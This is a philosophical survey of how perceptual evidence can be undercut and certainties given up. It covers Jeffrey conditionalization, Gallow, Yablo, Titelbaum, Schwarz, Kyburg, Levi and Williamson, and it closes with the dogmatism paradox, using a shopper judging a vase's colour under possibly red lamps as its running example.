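Jeffrey designed his rule to free people from certainty, but it leaves the shopper unable to take back even a probability of 0.95. This is awkward only if something could undercut an appearance report, and the case of the careless look at magenta suggests that something could.

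### A finer list of possibilities

In *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism*, Wagner (2011) replies that Weisberg misapplied the rule. The rule requires rigidity, which fails here because after the look red lamps *should* be less probable if the vase is red than if it isn't. She should have updated on possibilities for which rigidity holds. For instance, the look might change the probabilities of the four rows in the table to 0.09, 0.81, 0.09 and 0.01. The vase is then red with probability 0.9, this falls to 0.5 when she learns that the lamps are red, and she hasn't become certain of anything. Miller similarly argues that conditionalization is only part of the Bayesian account of learning from perception, and that the other part needn't preserve independence. Lange defended Jeffrey again in 2024, in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*.

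Wagner seems to be right that Jeffrey's rule doesn't force the shopper to ignore the lamps, but his reply makes the rule less useful. Suppose the assistant then tells her that the perfume she tried on earlier affects people's colour vision. If the perfume wasn't on her list, and she thought it irrelevant to everything that was, the five steps apply again and the news has no effect. So when she looks at the vase, her list has to include the perfume, dreams, tinted contact lenses and anything else that might later undercut her judgment. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* notes that this weakens one of the main arguments for the rule. Jeffrey's rule had an advantage over ordinary conditionalization because it is hard to find a sentence detailed enough to express exactly what a look tells us, but it is hardly easier to find a sufficiently detailed list.

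If the list covers every detail of the world, experience has to supply a probability for each one, which leaves nothing to calculate with the rule.

### Evidence that depends on the lighting

Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, accepts Weisberg's argument and offers a new rule. On his view, the evidence the shopper gets from her experience may depend on the lamps. If they are ordinary, her evidence is that the vase is red, but if they are red, she has no evidence about its colour.

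1. She divides the possibilities by her background theories, here "the lamps are ordinary" (0.9) and "the lamps are red" (0.1).
2. Within each theory, she conditionalizes on the evidence she has if that theory is true. This makes the vase certainly red if the lamps are ordinary, and leaves it at 0.5 if they are red.
3. She keeps the probabilities of the theories as they were and takes the average: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

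This gives the right-hand column of the table, so when she learns about the lamps, her probability falls back to 0.5.

Gallow shows a problem with the seemingly simpler approach of conditionalizing on "if the lamps are ordinary, the vase is red". In the example, Sabeen looks at a cube that is either red or green. The light is normal with probability 0.9, but it could be a trick light that is as likely to make the cube look red as green. If the cube looks red, she rules out "normal light, green cube", which lowers the probability of normal light to 0.82. If it looks green, she rules out "normal light, red cube", with the same result. She therefore knows before she looks that she will trust the light less afterward. A bookmaker could sell her a ticket for $99 that pays $110 if the light is normal, let her look, and then buy it back for $90.

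Gallow's rule avoids this, but its simple form has the opposite fault. Looking at something never changes the probabilities of the background theories, though sometimes it should. Red lamps would make any vase look red, so a red-looking vase should make the shopper suspect slightly more that the shop's red lamps are lighting it. The results can also depend on the order of the evidence. Gallow admits both faults and extends the rule to correct them. To make order irrelevant, for example, he has the person go back to her initial probabilities and apply all her evidence together.

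The rule does bring back a certainty, because after looking, the shopper gives probability 1 to "if the lamps are ordinary, the vase is red". She can't lose this certainty by conditionalizing on something she thought possible, yet the conditional could be false, for example if the vase is white and stands behind a sheet of red glass. Gallow can add such possibilities to the background theories, as he does with a drug that affects Sabeen's judgment. Each addition makes the certain premise weaker and less likely to be false, until it amounts to little more than the claim that the vase is red if nothing is misleading her.

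Gallow considers the related worry that nobody can revise the link between an experience and the evidence it provides under each theory. He replies that he set out to show only that *some* beliefs from experience can be undercut, and that Sabeen needn't have any beliefs about this link. This is fair, because a link she has no view about isn't one of her premises.

### How the news arrived

The latest challenge to rigidity concerns cases in which the evidence is certain. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) imagines that Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin and we have bet on three heads. We then learn that Al's or Betty's coin landed heads.

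Suppose we learn that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads by reading on a sign that they did not both land tails. Three equally likely results remain for the two coins, so the chance that both are heads is 1/3, and the chance of three heads is 1/6. Suppose instead that we see one of the two coins land heads, without knowing whose it is, while the other is still in the air. The coin in the air has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, so the chance of three heads is 1/4. In both cases we have become certain that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads, but we should draw different conclusions.

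Yablo therefore proposes *active conditioning*, in which an experience can change the probability of the evidence and also the probabilities of the different ways it could be true. A defender of ordinary conditionalization can answer that in the second case we learned something more specific, that the coin on the left landed heads, and that conditionalizing on this gives 1/4. Yablo concedes that nothing is definitively wrong with this answer, but doubts that people can always spell out the further details of how they learned something. His rule allows those details to affect their probabilities anyway. But it also makes Carnap's question harder, because we now have to explain how an experience fixes two sets of numbers instead of one.

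### Taking certainties back

Jeffrey showed how to learn without becoming certain of anything, but under his rule, anyone who does become certain of something stays certain of it. In *Quitting Certainties* (2013), Michael Titelbaum proposed an approach on which people can become certain of their evidence and later lose that certainty. In effect, a person has one set of initial probabilities, and her probabilities at any time are those initial ones conditional on whatever she is certain of at that time.

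This handles forgetting well. If the shopper was certain on Monday that the vase stood on the top shelf, and by Friday has forgotten, her probabilities on Friday should be her initial ones given everything she still remembers. Under ordinary conditionalization, she could never rationally lose that certainty. It also gives the right result for the lamps. If she was certain that the vase was red, but gives up that certainty and becomes certain that the lamps are red, her probability that the vase is red returns to 0.5.

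But the framework doesn't explain why the news about the lamps should make her drop her certainty. Whoever applies the framework has to specify which certainties the shopper has at each time, and Titelbaum admits he has no satisfactory treatment of cases in which a defeater makes someone withdraw a certainty. His approach doesn't reintroduce an unrevisable premise, since any certainty drawn from experience can be given up. The initial probabilities stay fixed, but they describe how she would respond to evidence and aren't something she has learned.

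### Certainty about a signal

Schwarz asks how to build a robot that learns well from a camera. The camera can send the same signal when a red cube is under white light and when a white cube is under red light, so the robot shouldn't become certain of anything about the cube. To update its probabilities correctly, it needs expectations about which signals it will get in which circumstances, and it can then conditionalize on the signal. But it would be absurd to require a robot that looks for mushrooms to have beliefs about the electrical events in its own camera. Schwarz instead gives each signal a bare tag, such as "A", and has the robot conditionalize on the tag. He calls the tags *imaginary propositions*, by analogy with imaginary numbers, because they don't describe any way the world could be.

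Suppose the robot gives red, green and blue a probability of 1/3 each for a tablecloth, and expects tag A with probability 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. When A arrives, the probability of green rises to 1/2 and the others fall to 1/4 each. If the robot looks again from the same place, it already expects A, so the second look changes almost nothing, which answers Garber's objection. The example also answers Carnap's question, because the robot's beliefs about the cloth usually change as Jeffrey's rule requires, and the tag determines the new probabilities. The robot can discount a red appearance when it knows about red lamps, because it expects the tag for red under those lamps whatever colour the object is.

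So the reasoner becomes certain again, this time permanently, but only of something that can't be false because it makes no claim about the world. Schwarz writes that experience gives unrevisable support only to "imaginary propositions without real empirical content". Sellars would have been suspicious of such a foundation. Schwarz answers that the robot doesn't use the tags as premises from which to infer its beliefs, and that people needn't have words or concepts for their own tags.

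The tags are therefore not the premises that classical foundationalists wanted, and they can't justify beliefs about the world on their own. A robot with perverse initial expectations could treat the tag for a red strip of litmus paper as strong evidence that the paper is blue. Schwarz agrees that reasonable expectations must be limited further, but leaves open where these limits come from. His robot also needs a perfect memory. If a fault replaced a stored A with a B, the robot would be certain that it had received B, even after an engineer showed it the fault.

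### Evidence without uncertain evidence

Henry Kyburg thought Jeffrey's rule was unnecessary. In *Representing Knowledge and Evidence for Decision* (1986), he says that wherever the rule is plausible, we can get the same result by adding a statement to the person's language and conditionalizing on it. In the candlelight example, we can add the statement "the cloth gave me just this impression", with a probability of 0.7 if the cloth is green, 0.25 if it is blue and 0.0375 if it is violet. Conditionalizing on this statement changes the probabilities of green, blue and violet from 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. If the impression bears on the sale only through the colour, the probability of a sale falls to 0.42, as before.

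That seems to lead back to a permanent certainty, this time about an impression. Kyburg avoids it by giving up the idea that people should always learn by conditionalizing. On his view, a statement counts as evidence only as long as it is unlikely enough to be mistaken. He keeps one set of statements as evidence and another as practical certainties, which are probable enough, given the evidence, for people to act on.

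How probable a statement must be to count as practically certain depends on what is at stake. If the most lopsided bet that anyone could make is 99 to 1, a probability above 0.99 is as good as certainty. Kyburg then sets the standard for evidence at the square root of 0.99, about 0.995, so that two pieces of evidence together still reach 0.99. Every practical certainty depends on the current evidence and can be lost when that evidence changes. He insists on keeping practical certainties separate from the evidence. If a statement joined the evidence just because the rest of the evidence made it probable, it would then have a probability of 1 on that evidence, and nothing could remove it.

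Everything in this scheme can be revised. Kyburg argues that anything incorrigible would have no empirical content. He allows that "Red patch here now" might be an exception, but suspects that such reports have no *useful* content.

Kyburg also has a practical argument against doing without accepted evidence. Someone who is certain of nothing needs a probability for every combination of answers to the questions she has views about. Just 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion such combinations. He adds that it is hard to say where these probabilities would come from, or how people could settle disagreements about them.

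These are good reasons for people to take some evidence for granted, but a fixed standard for evidence makes small changes matter too much. If the standard is 0.995, a thermometer's readings count as evidence when 0.4 percent of them are wrong. If the error rate turns out to be 0.6 percent, none of them count, whereas Jeffrey could have made each of them slightly less probable.

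## Can a premise be fully relied on now and given up later?

On Kyburg's account, people take a statement for granted while it counts as evidence and stop when it no longer does. The American philosopher Isaac Levi argued that the shopper can be certain today that the vase is red and also accept that she may have good reason to change her mind tomorrow. Accepting this may seem to require her to allow some chance now that the vase isn't red, but Levi argued that it doesn't.

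Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, recounts that Levi was at first a fallibilist, someone who holds that any of our beliefs about the world might be false. This was hard to reconcile with the fact that we accept many things as true, and Levi later said that he had coped "by remaining in a fog of confusion". By 1971 he had concluded that a belief can be open to revision without being doubtful now. Bengt Hansson (2010), in *Infallibility and Incorrigibility*, describes this as the difference between maximum certainty and permanent certainty. Levi called a premise with maximum certainty "infallible", but "settled" is less confusing.

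### What it is for a premise to be settled

Levi represents what a person accepts as a set of statements, her *corpus*, which contains everything that follows from it. The *serious possibilities* for her are exactly those consistent with her corpus. If "the vase is red" is in the shopper's corpus, she gives it probability 1 and rules out a white vase as completely as a round square. Tamminga (2003), in *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology*, quotes Levi's remark that in daily life and science we "discount utterly all sorts of logical possibilities". For example, someone buying a vase thinks about its price and whether it will match, without reserving a small probability for its being a hologram.

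In *Isaac Levi's Potentially Surprising Epistemological Picture*, Spohn explains that the premises a person fully relies on get probability 1 because they mark out the cases over which she spreads her other probabilities. It doesn't follow that she would bet her life on them.

Levi took from the pragmatist Charles Peirce the idea that doubt needs a positive reason, and that the mere possibility of error isn't enough. Olsson illustrates this with the Iraq war. Before the invasion, George W. Bush and his advisers presumably regarded it as settled that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. On Levi's view, they had to justify this belief to the public but not to themselves, and from their standpoint there was no point in letting the inspectors continue. Levi could say that they settled the matter too early. But the example shows a drawback of treating a premise as settled, because someone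 who is certain of it has no reason to check it.

An obvious objection is that people have often been certain of things that were false, so some of our present certainties must be false too. Levi answered that we can recognise past mistakes only by relying on what we accept now. This answer seems inadequate. A physicist can use today's value for the speed of light to show that the 1941 value was wrong, and can still infer from many such mistakes that some other constant in her handbook is wrong, though she can't tell which. Levi has to reject this inference, because if her corpus contains every entry in the handbook, it also contains the conclusion that they are all correct.

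### Reasons for giving up a certainty

If the shopper is certain that the vase is red, it is hard to see what reason she could have to stop believing it.

1. As she sees it now, everything in her corpus is true.
2. So if she drops a statement, she loses a truth.
3. Dropping it can't save her from error, because by her lights there is no error to be saved from.

Levi accepted this, so he held that nobody removes a statement from her corpus to avoid error. According to Tamminga, he allowed only two other reasons for removing one.

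One reason to give up a premise is contradiction. People have routines for getting information, such as looking, reading a thermometer or asking an expert, and they add whatever statement the routine produces. Suppose the shopper carries the vase to the window and it looks white. Her routine adds "the vase is white" to a corpus that already contains "the vase is red". Every statement now follows from her corpus, so it no longer separates serious possibilities from the rest, and she has to give something up. She can stop trusting looks at that window and keep "red", drop "red" and keep "white", or suspend judgment about both. Unlike a reasoner who follows AGM, she needn't accept the latest input.

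Olsson objected that she can't choose among these options, because someone who accepts a contradiction (a condition Gärdenfors called "epistemic hell") can't deliberate about anything. Levi (2003), in *Contracting from epistemic hell is routine*, granted this and replied that she can follow a routine chosen while her beliefs were still consistent, as sailors follow a fire drill worked out before any fire.

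But it isn't clear how she should choose the routine. If she is certain that the vase is red, the best routine seems to be to distrust any appearance to the contrary, since any other routine might make her give up a truth.

Levi's other reason for giving up a premise is to assess a rival view fairly. A wartime physicist who took 299,776 ± 4 km/s as the settled speed of light couldn't fairly compare it with the higher value that worked better for radar, because her corpus ruled that value out. On Levi's view, she could suspend judgment between the two, since the higher value seemed able to explain the radar errors, and use further measurements to decide. She should do so only if a fair comparison is worth the information she loses in the meantime.

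If the physicist suspends judgment, she still risks ending up with a belief that she now regards as false. Levi answered that she should worry about error only at the next step of her inquiry, and suspending judgment can't add a false belief because it adds no beliefs. Olsson explains that Levi needed this restriction because, if the physicist aimed at the whole truth in the long run, she could never give up a belief, as she might not get it back. But Levi let her look many steps ahead when she considers how much information she could gain, and it is hard to see why she should look only one step ahead for error.

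It would be more natural to say that the physicist treats the value as settled when she calculates distances, but not when she asks whether it is right. Levi couldn't say this, because he wanted a person to use a single standard of serious possibility for all her questions.

The red lamps are awkward for Levi too. "The lamps are red" doesn't contradict "the vase is red", so the shopper can believe the assistant and still believe the vase is red. If she had also accepted "the lamps are ordinary", she must give that up, but she loses less information if she keeps "the vase is red". Levi could say that the remark makes the question of the vase's colour worth reopening, but the obvious reason to reopen it is that she may be wrong, and he has ruled that reason out.

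Levi exempted very little from revision. According to Tamminga, the protected part of a corpus, the *urcorpus*, contains logic, mathematics, set theory, and whatever a person needs to judge proposals for changing her mind, such as a conception of error. Observation reports, statistical claims and scientific laws can all be removed. Tamminga adds that Levi has no way to describe a change of logic, which John von Neumann and others thought quantum physics called for.

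### Kyburg and the lottery

Kyburg's practical certainties are settled premises too, but a statement qualifies as one by being probable enough. If a person acts on whatever is at least 0.9 probable, his square-root rule requires each piece of her evidence to be at least about 0.95 probable. She can then act on the conjunction of two independent pieces of evidence that just meet this standard, but not on the conjunction of three, which may be only about 0.85 probable.

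Kyburg needs no separate theory of reasons for giving up practical certainties, because they lapse when new evidence makes them less probable. The lamps are therefore no problem for his view. Once the shopper's evidence includes red lamps, the probability that the vase is red falls below 0.9 and she stops acting on that claim.

The evidence can also change. In one of Kyburg's examples, someone weighs an object and accepts that it weighs 23.65 ± 0.02 grams. An engineer can design a machine using that weight without allowing for the chance that it is wrong. Two more weighings then give 23.60 ± 0.02 grams, which is incompatible with the first result. If nothing is wrong with the scales, the pooled figure of 23.62 ± 0.015 grams replaces both.

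In 1961 Kyburg described the lottery paradox, a difficulty for anyone who accepts statements because they are probable. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, ticket 1 has a 99.9 percent chance of losing, so on this view we should accept that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. If we may combine the statements we accept, we have to accept that no ticket will win, though we know that one will.

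Kyburg responded by denying that accepted statements can always be combined. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, he accepts that any given ticket will lose if acceptance requires a probability of at least 0.9. He also accepts that tickets 1 to 50 will all lose, which is 95 percent probable, but not that tickets 1 to 200 will all lose, which is 80 percent probable.

He gives a more ordinary reason for the same policy. Suppose a method of measuring length has errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If we state every result with a margin of ± 0.8, or four standard deviations, only about 1 in 16,000 will be wrong, so it is reasonable to accept each one. But if the errors are independent, the chance that 100,000 such results are all right is about 0.2 percent, so we should also accept that at least one is wrong. The physicist with the handbook is in this position,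 and Kyburg's account of it seems better than Levi's.

But this approach limits what the shopper can infer from the statements she accepts. Suppose she is 92 percent sure that the vase is red and 92 percent sure that anything red matches her tablecloth, and she accepts both statements. If they are independent, they are only 85 percent probable together, so she can't conclude from them that the vase will match. Loui uses this feature of Kyburg's system to make sense of Israel's complaint about modus ponens. The shopper also has to remember how probable her premises are, although she settled them partly so that she could stop thinking about that.

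Levi still allowed accepted statements to be combined, but accepted fewer of them. Levi (2016), in *How infallible but corrigible full belief is possible*, says that William James should have told us to seek *information*, rather than truth, and avoid error. To balance the two aims, a person starts with a question and lists the possible answers. She gives each answer a probability and a share of the informational value, which measures what she would gain by ruling it out. She rules out every answer whose probability is less than its share multiplied by her *boldness*, a number no greater than 1. If she asks which of the 1,000 tickets will win, each answer has a probability of 0.001 and a share of 0.001, so she rules out none, however bold she is.

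But the result depends on the question. If she asks only whether ticket 7 will win, there are two answers, each with a share of 0.5. With a boldness of 0.5, she rules out any answer whose probability is below 0.25, so she becomes certain that ticket 7 will lose and should be willing to sell it for a penny. If she then asks about the other tickets one at a time, she will rule out 996 tickets and be certain that the winner is among the last four, whichever those are. Levi could insist that anyone interested in all the tickets should ask about them together. But Olsson also finds it uncomfortable that, on Levi's theory, a person can know that her own ticket won't win. Kyburg complained that Levi doesn't explain where the list of answers, the shares and the boldness come from.

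### Evidence as knowledge

Levi and Kyburg both allow a false statement to serve as a settled premise. Williamson doesn't allow one to serve as evidence, since he equates a person's evidence with what she knows, and nobody can know something false. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* he argues that even a justified true belief may not be evidence. Suppose you watch a film of someone drawing balls from a bag and putting each one back, and you pause it after a long run of red balls. You reasonably believe that the next ball was red, and it was. Your evidence is still consistent with the next ball having been black, but not with the first ball having been black. The best explanation seems to be that you know the colour of the first ball but not of the next.

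If evidence is knowledge, a person can't always tell whether a premise belongs to her evidence. Tamminga discusses an example of Norman Malcolm's, in which a man tells his friends that he knows there is water in a gorge because he saw plenty there that morning. If they find water, they will agree that he knew, but if they find the gorge dry, they will say that he only believed it, though his reasons were the same. Similarly, physicists in 1941 could treat the accepted speed of light as settled, but on this view it was never part of their evidence.

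People can also lose evidence. Lasonen Aarnio (2010), in *Unreasonable knowledge*, describes a case of Williamson's in which Fred watches himself put one red ball and one black ball into a bag, so his evidence includes "there is a black ball in the bag", with probability 1. He then draws a ball 10,000 times, putting it back each time, and it is always red. If he only conditionalized on the draws, he would remain certain that there is a black ball, however many red balls he drew. Yet someone who had started with a one-in-a-million chance that both balls were red should think it about as likely as not that both are red after 20 red draws. On Williamson's view, Fred at some point stops knowing that there is a black ball. That proposition is then no longer part of his evidence, and what he still knows can make it very improbable.

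### The dogmatism paradox

A puzzle of Saul Kripke's, which Gilbert Harman published in *Thought* (1973), seems to show that nobody should ever lose knowledge in this way.

1. The shopper knows that the vase is red.
2. Any evidence against this is evidence against a truth, so it is misleading.
3. She can work this out, so she knows that any such evidence is misleading.
4. People should ignore evidence that they know to be misleading.
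5. So she should ignore any evidence that the vase isn't red.

If this argument were sound, everything she knows could serve as an unrevisable premise. Harman answered that getting new evidence can change what a person knows. Before the assistant speaks, the shopper knows that evidence against her belief would be misleading. After he mentions the lamps, she no longer knows that the vase is red, so she doesn't know that his remark is misleading and has no excuse for ignoring it.

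Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, explains why Kripke thought Harman's answer left part of the puzzle unsolved. The answer doesn't show why the shopper shouldn't take precautions *beforehand*, while she still knows, such as not talking to shop assistants or swallowing a pill that would stop her from changing her mind about the vase. As she sees it, the pill could only protect a true belief. Levi's shopper had the same difficulty when she chose a routine for handling contradictions.

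Salow replies that someone who is entitled to a belief should usually expect not to meet strong evidence against it. A reader who learns from *The Times* that Arsenal won should expect *The Guardian* to report a win too, so he has no reason to avoid reading it. Likewise, if the shopper thinks she might find red lamps when she looks up, she shouldn't have taken the vase's appearance at face value.

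There are exceptions. Suppose a suitcase feels like it weighs 15 kg, and you believe it weighs between 12 and 18. You leave open that it weighs more than 17.5 kg, but if you learned that it did, you would have to admit that your estimate was poor and that it might weigh 18 kg or more. So finding out whether it weighs more than 17.5 kg seems either to change nothing or to cost you a true belief. Salow answers that you should compare finding out with not finding out on the supposition that they lead to different results. They do so only if the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg, and on *that* supposition you don't believe it weighs less than 18. So you have no reason to protect the belief.

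Levi's shopper could choose her routine in the same way, by asking what she should believe on the supposition that the vase looks white at the window. She should then believe that it probably isn't red. But she can't reach this answer if she gives "the vase is red" a probability of 1 and works out her suppositions by conditionalization, since the vase will then be red on every supposition she considers possible. To plan sensibly, she has to be able to set aside a settled premise when she supposes that there is evidence against it.

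### Weak evidence

*The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone* (Simpson 2024) describes a further problem, which Lasonen Aarnio raised in 2014. Suppose another customer glances across the shop and says that the vase looks orange to him. His remark is too weak to destroy the shopper's knowledge that the vase is red, so she can conclude that the remark is misleading. Yet it seems that she should become slightly less confident. Harman's supporters must either let her ignore the remark, which is dogmatic, or deny that people may ignore evidence they know to be misleading. Lasonen Aarnio thinks this denial "sounds bizarre".

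Simpson rejects the third step of the paradox. His example is Elena, who knows she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. She also realises that if a trustworthy friend told her the exam was off, she couldn't reasonably dismiss it. So she isn't in a position to conclude that all evidence against the exam is misleading. Yet this conclusion follows in one short step from something she knows. If Simpson is right, people can know something, see what follows from it, and still not be in a position to know what follows. *Dogmatism repuzzled* (2010) had already argued that the paradox challenges the principle that knowledge extends to such consequences. Giving up that principle would be a serious loss, since we rely on it whenever we extend our knowledge by deduction.

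Kyburg's scheme suggests a less drastic solution. When we question the evidence itself, he says, we move up a level and judge it by a stricter body of evidence. The shopper may therefore use "the vase is red" as a premise when she wonders about her tablecloth, but not when she wonders how sure to be that the vase is red. In the paradox, she uses it for the second purpose. Williamson can't adopt this solution as it stands, because on his view whatever she knows has probability 1 whichever question she asks.

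### Does strong evidence destroy knowledge?

Lasonen Aarnio also doubts the assumption behind Harman's answer. In her main example, Suzy sees in normal light that an object is red. A reliable authority then tells her, wrongly, that red lamps are shining on it, but she stubbornly keeps believing it is red. On one well-known account, a person knows something only if she couldn't easily have been wrong in a similar case. Suzy's belief met this condition at first because her eyes were good and the light was normal. If she has simply kept the belief, it still meets the condition, since the authority's mistake changed neither her eyes nor the light.

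Harman's supporters could reply that Suzy no longer holds her belief in the same way. At first she trusted her eyes, but now she is trusting them against an expert, and people who do that are often wrong. This reply fits someone who reconsiders the question and decides that the expert must be mistaken, but it fits less well if Suzy never reconsiders.

Even so, most people feel that Suzy has lost her knowledge. BonJour relied on a similar feeling in his example of Samantha, who believes through reliable clairvoyance that the president is in New York while every news report places him in Washington. Lasonen Aarnio explains the feeling by separating knowledge from reasonableness. Reasonable people follow policies that generally lead to knowledge, and ignoring experts isn't such a policy. We can therefore criticise Suzy for ignoring experts without denying that she still knows, just as we can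 criticise a driver who never looks at junctions without denying that she got home safely.

This defence is consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with Williamson's view of evidence. If Suzy still knows that the object is red, then on his view that fact is still part of her evidence and has probability 1. Her evidence therefore guarantees that the object is red, even though she would be unreasonable to keep believing it. Anyone who thinks that reasonable people follow their evidence must reject either the defence or Williamson's view.

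The dispute makes little practical difference to the shopper. If Harman is right, she stops knowing that the vase is red when the assistant mentions the lamps. If Lasonen Aarnio is right, she could go on knowing it for as long as she refused to listen to him, but she would still have good reason to withdraw the judgment.
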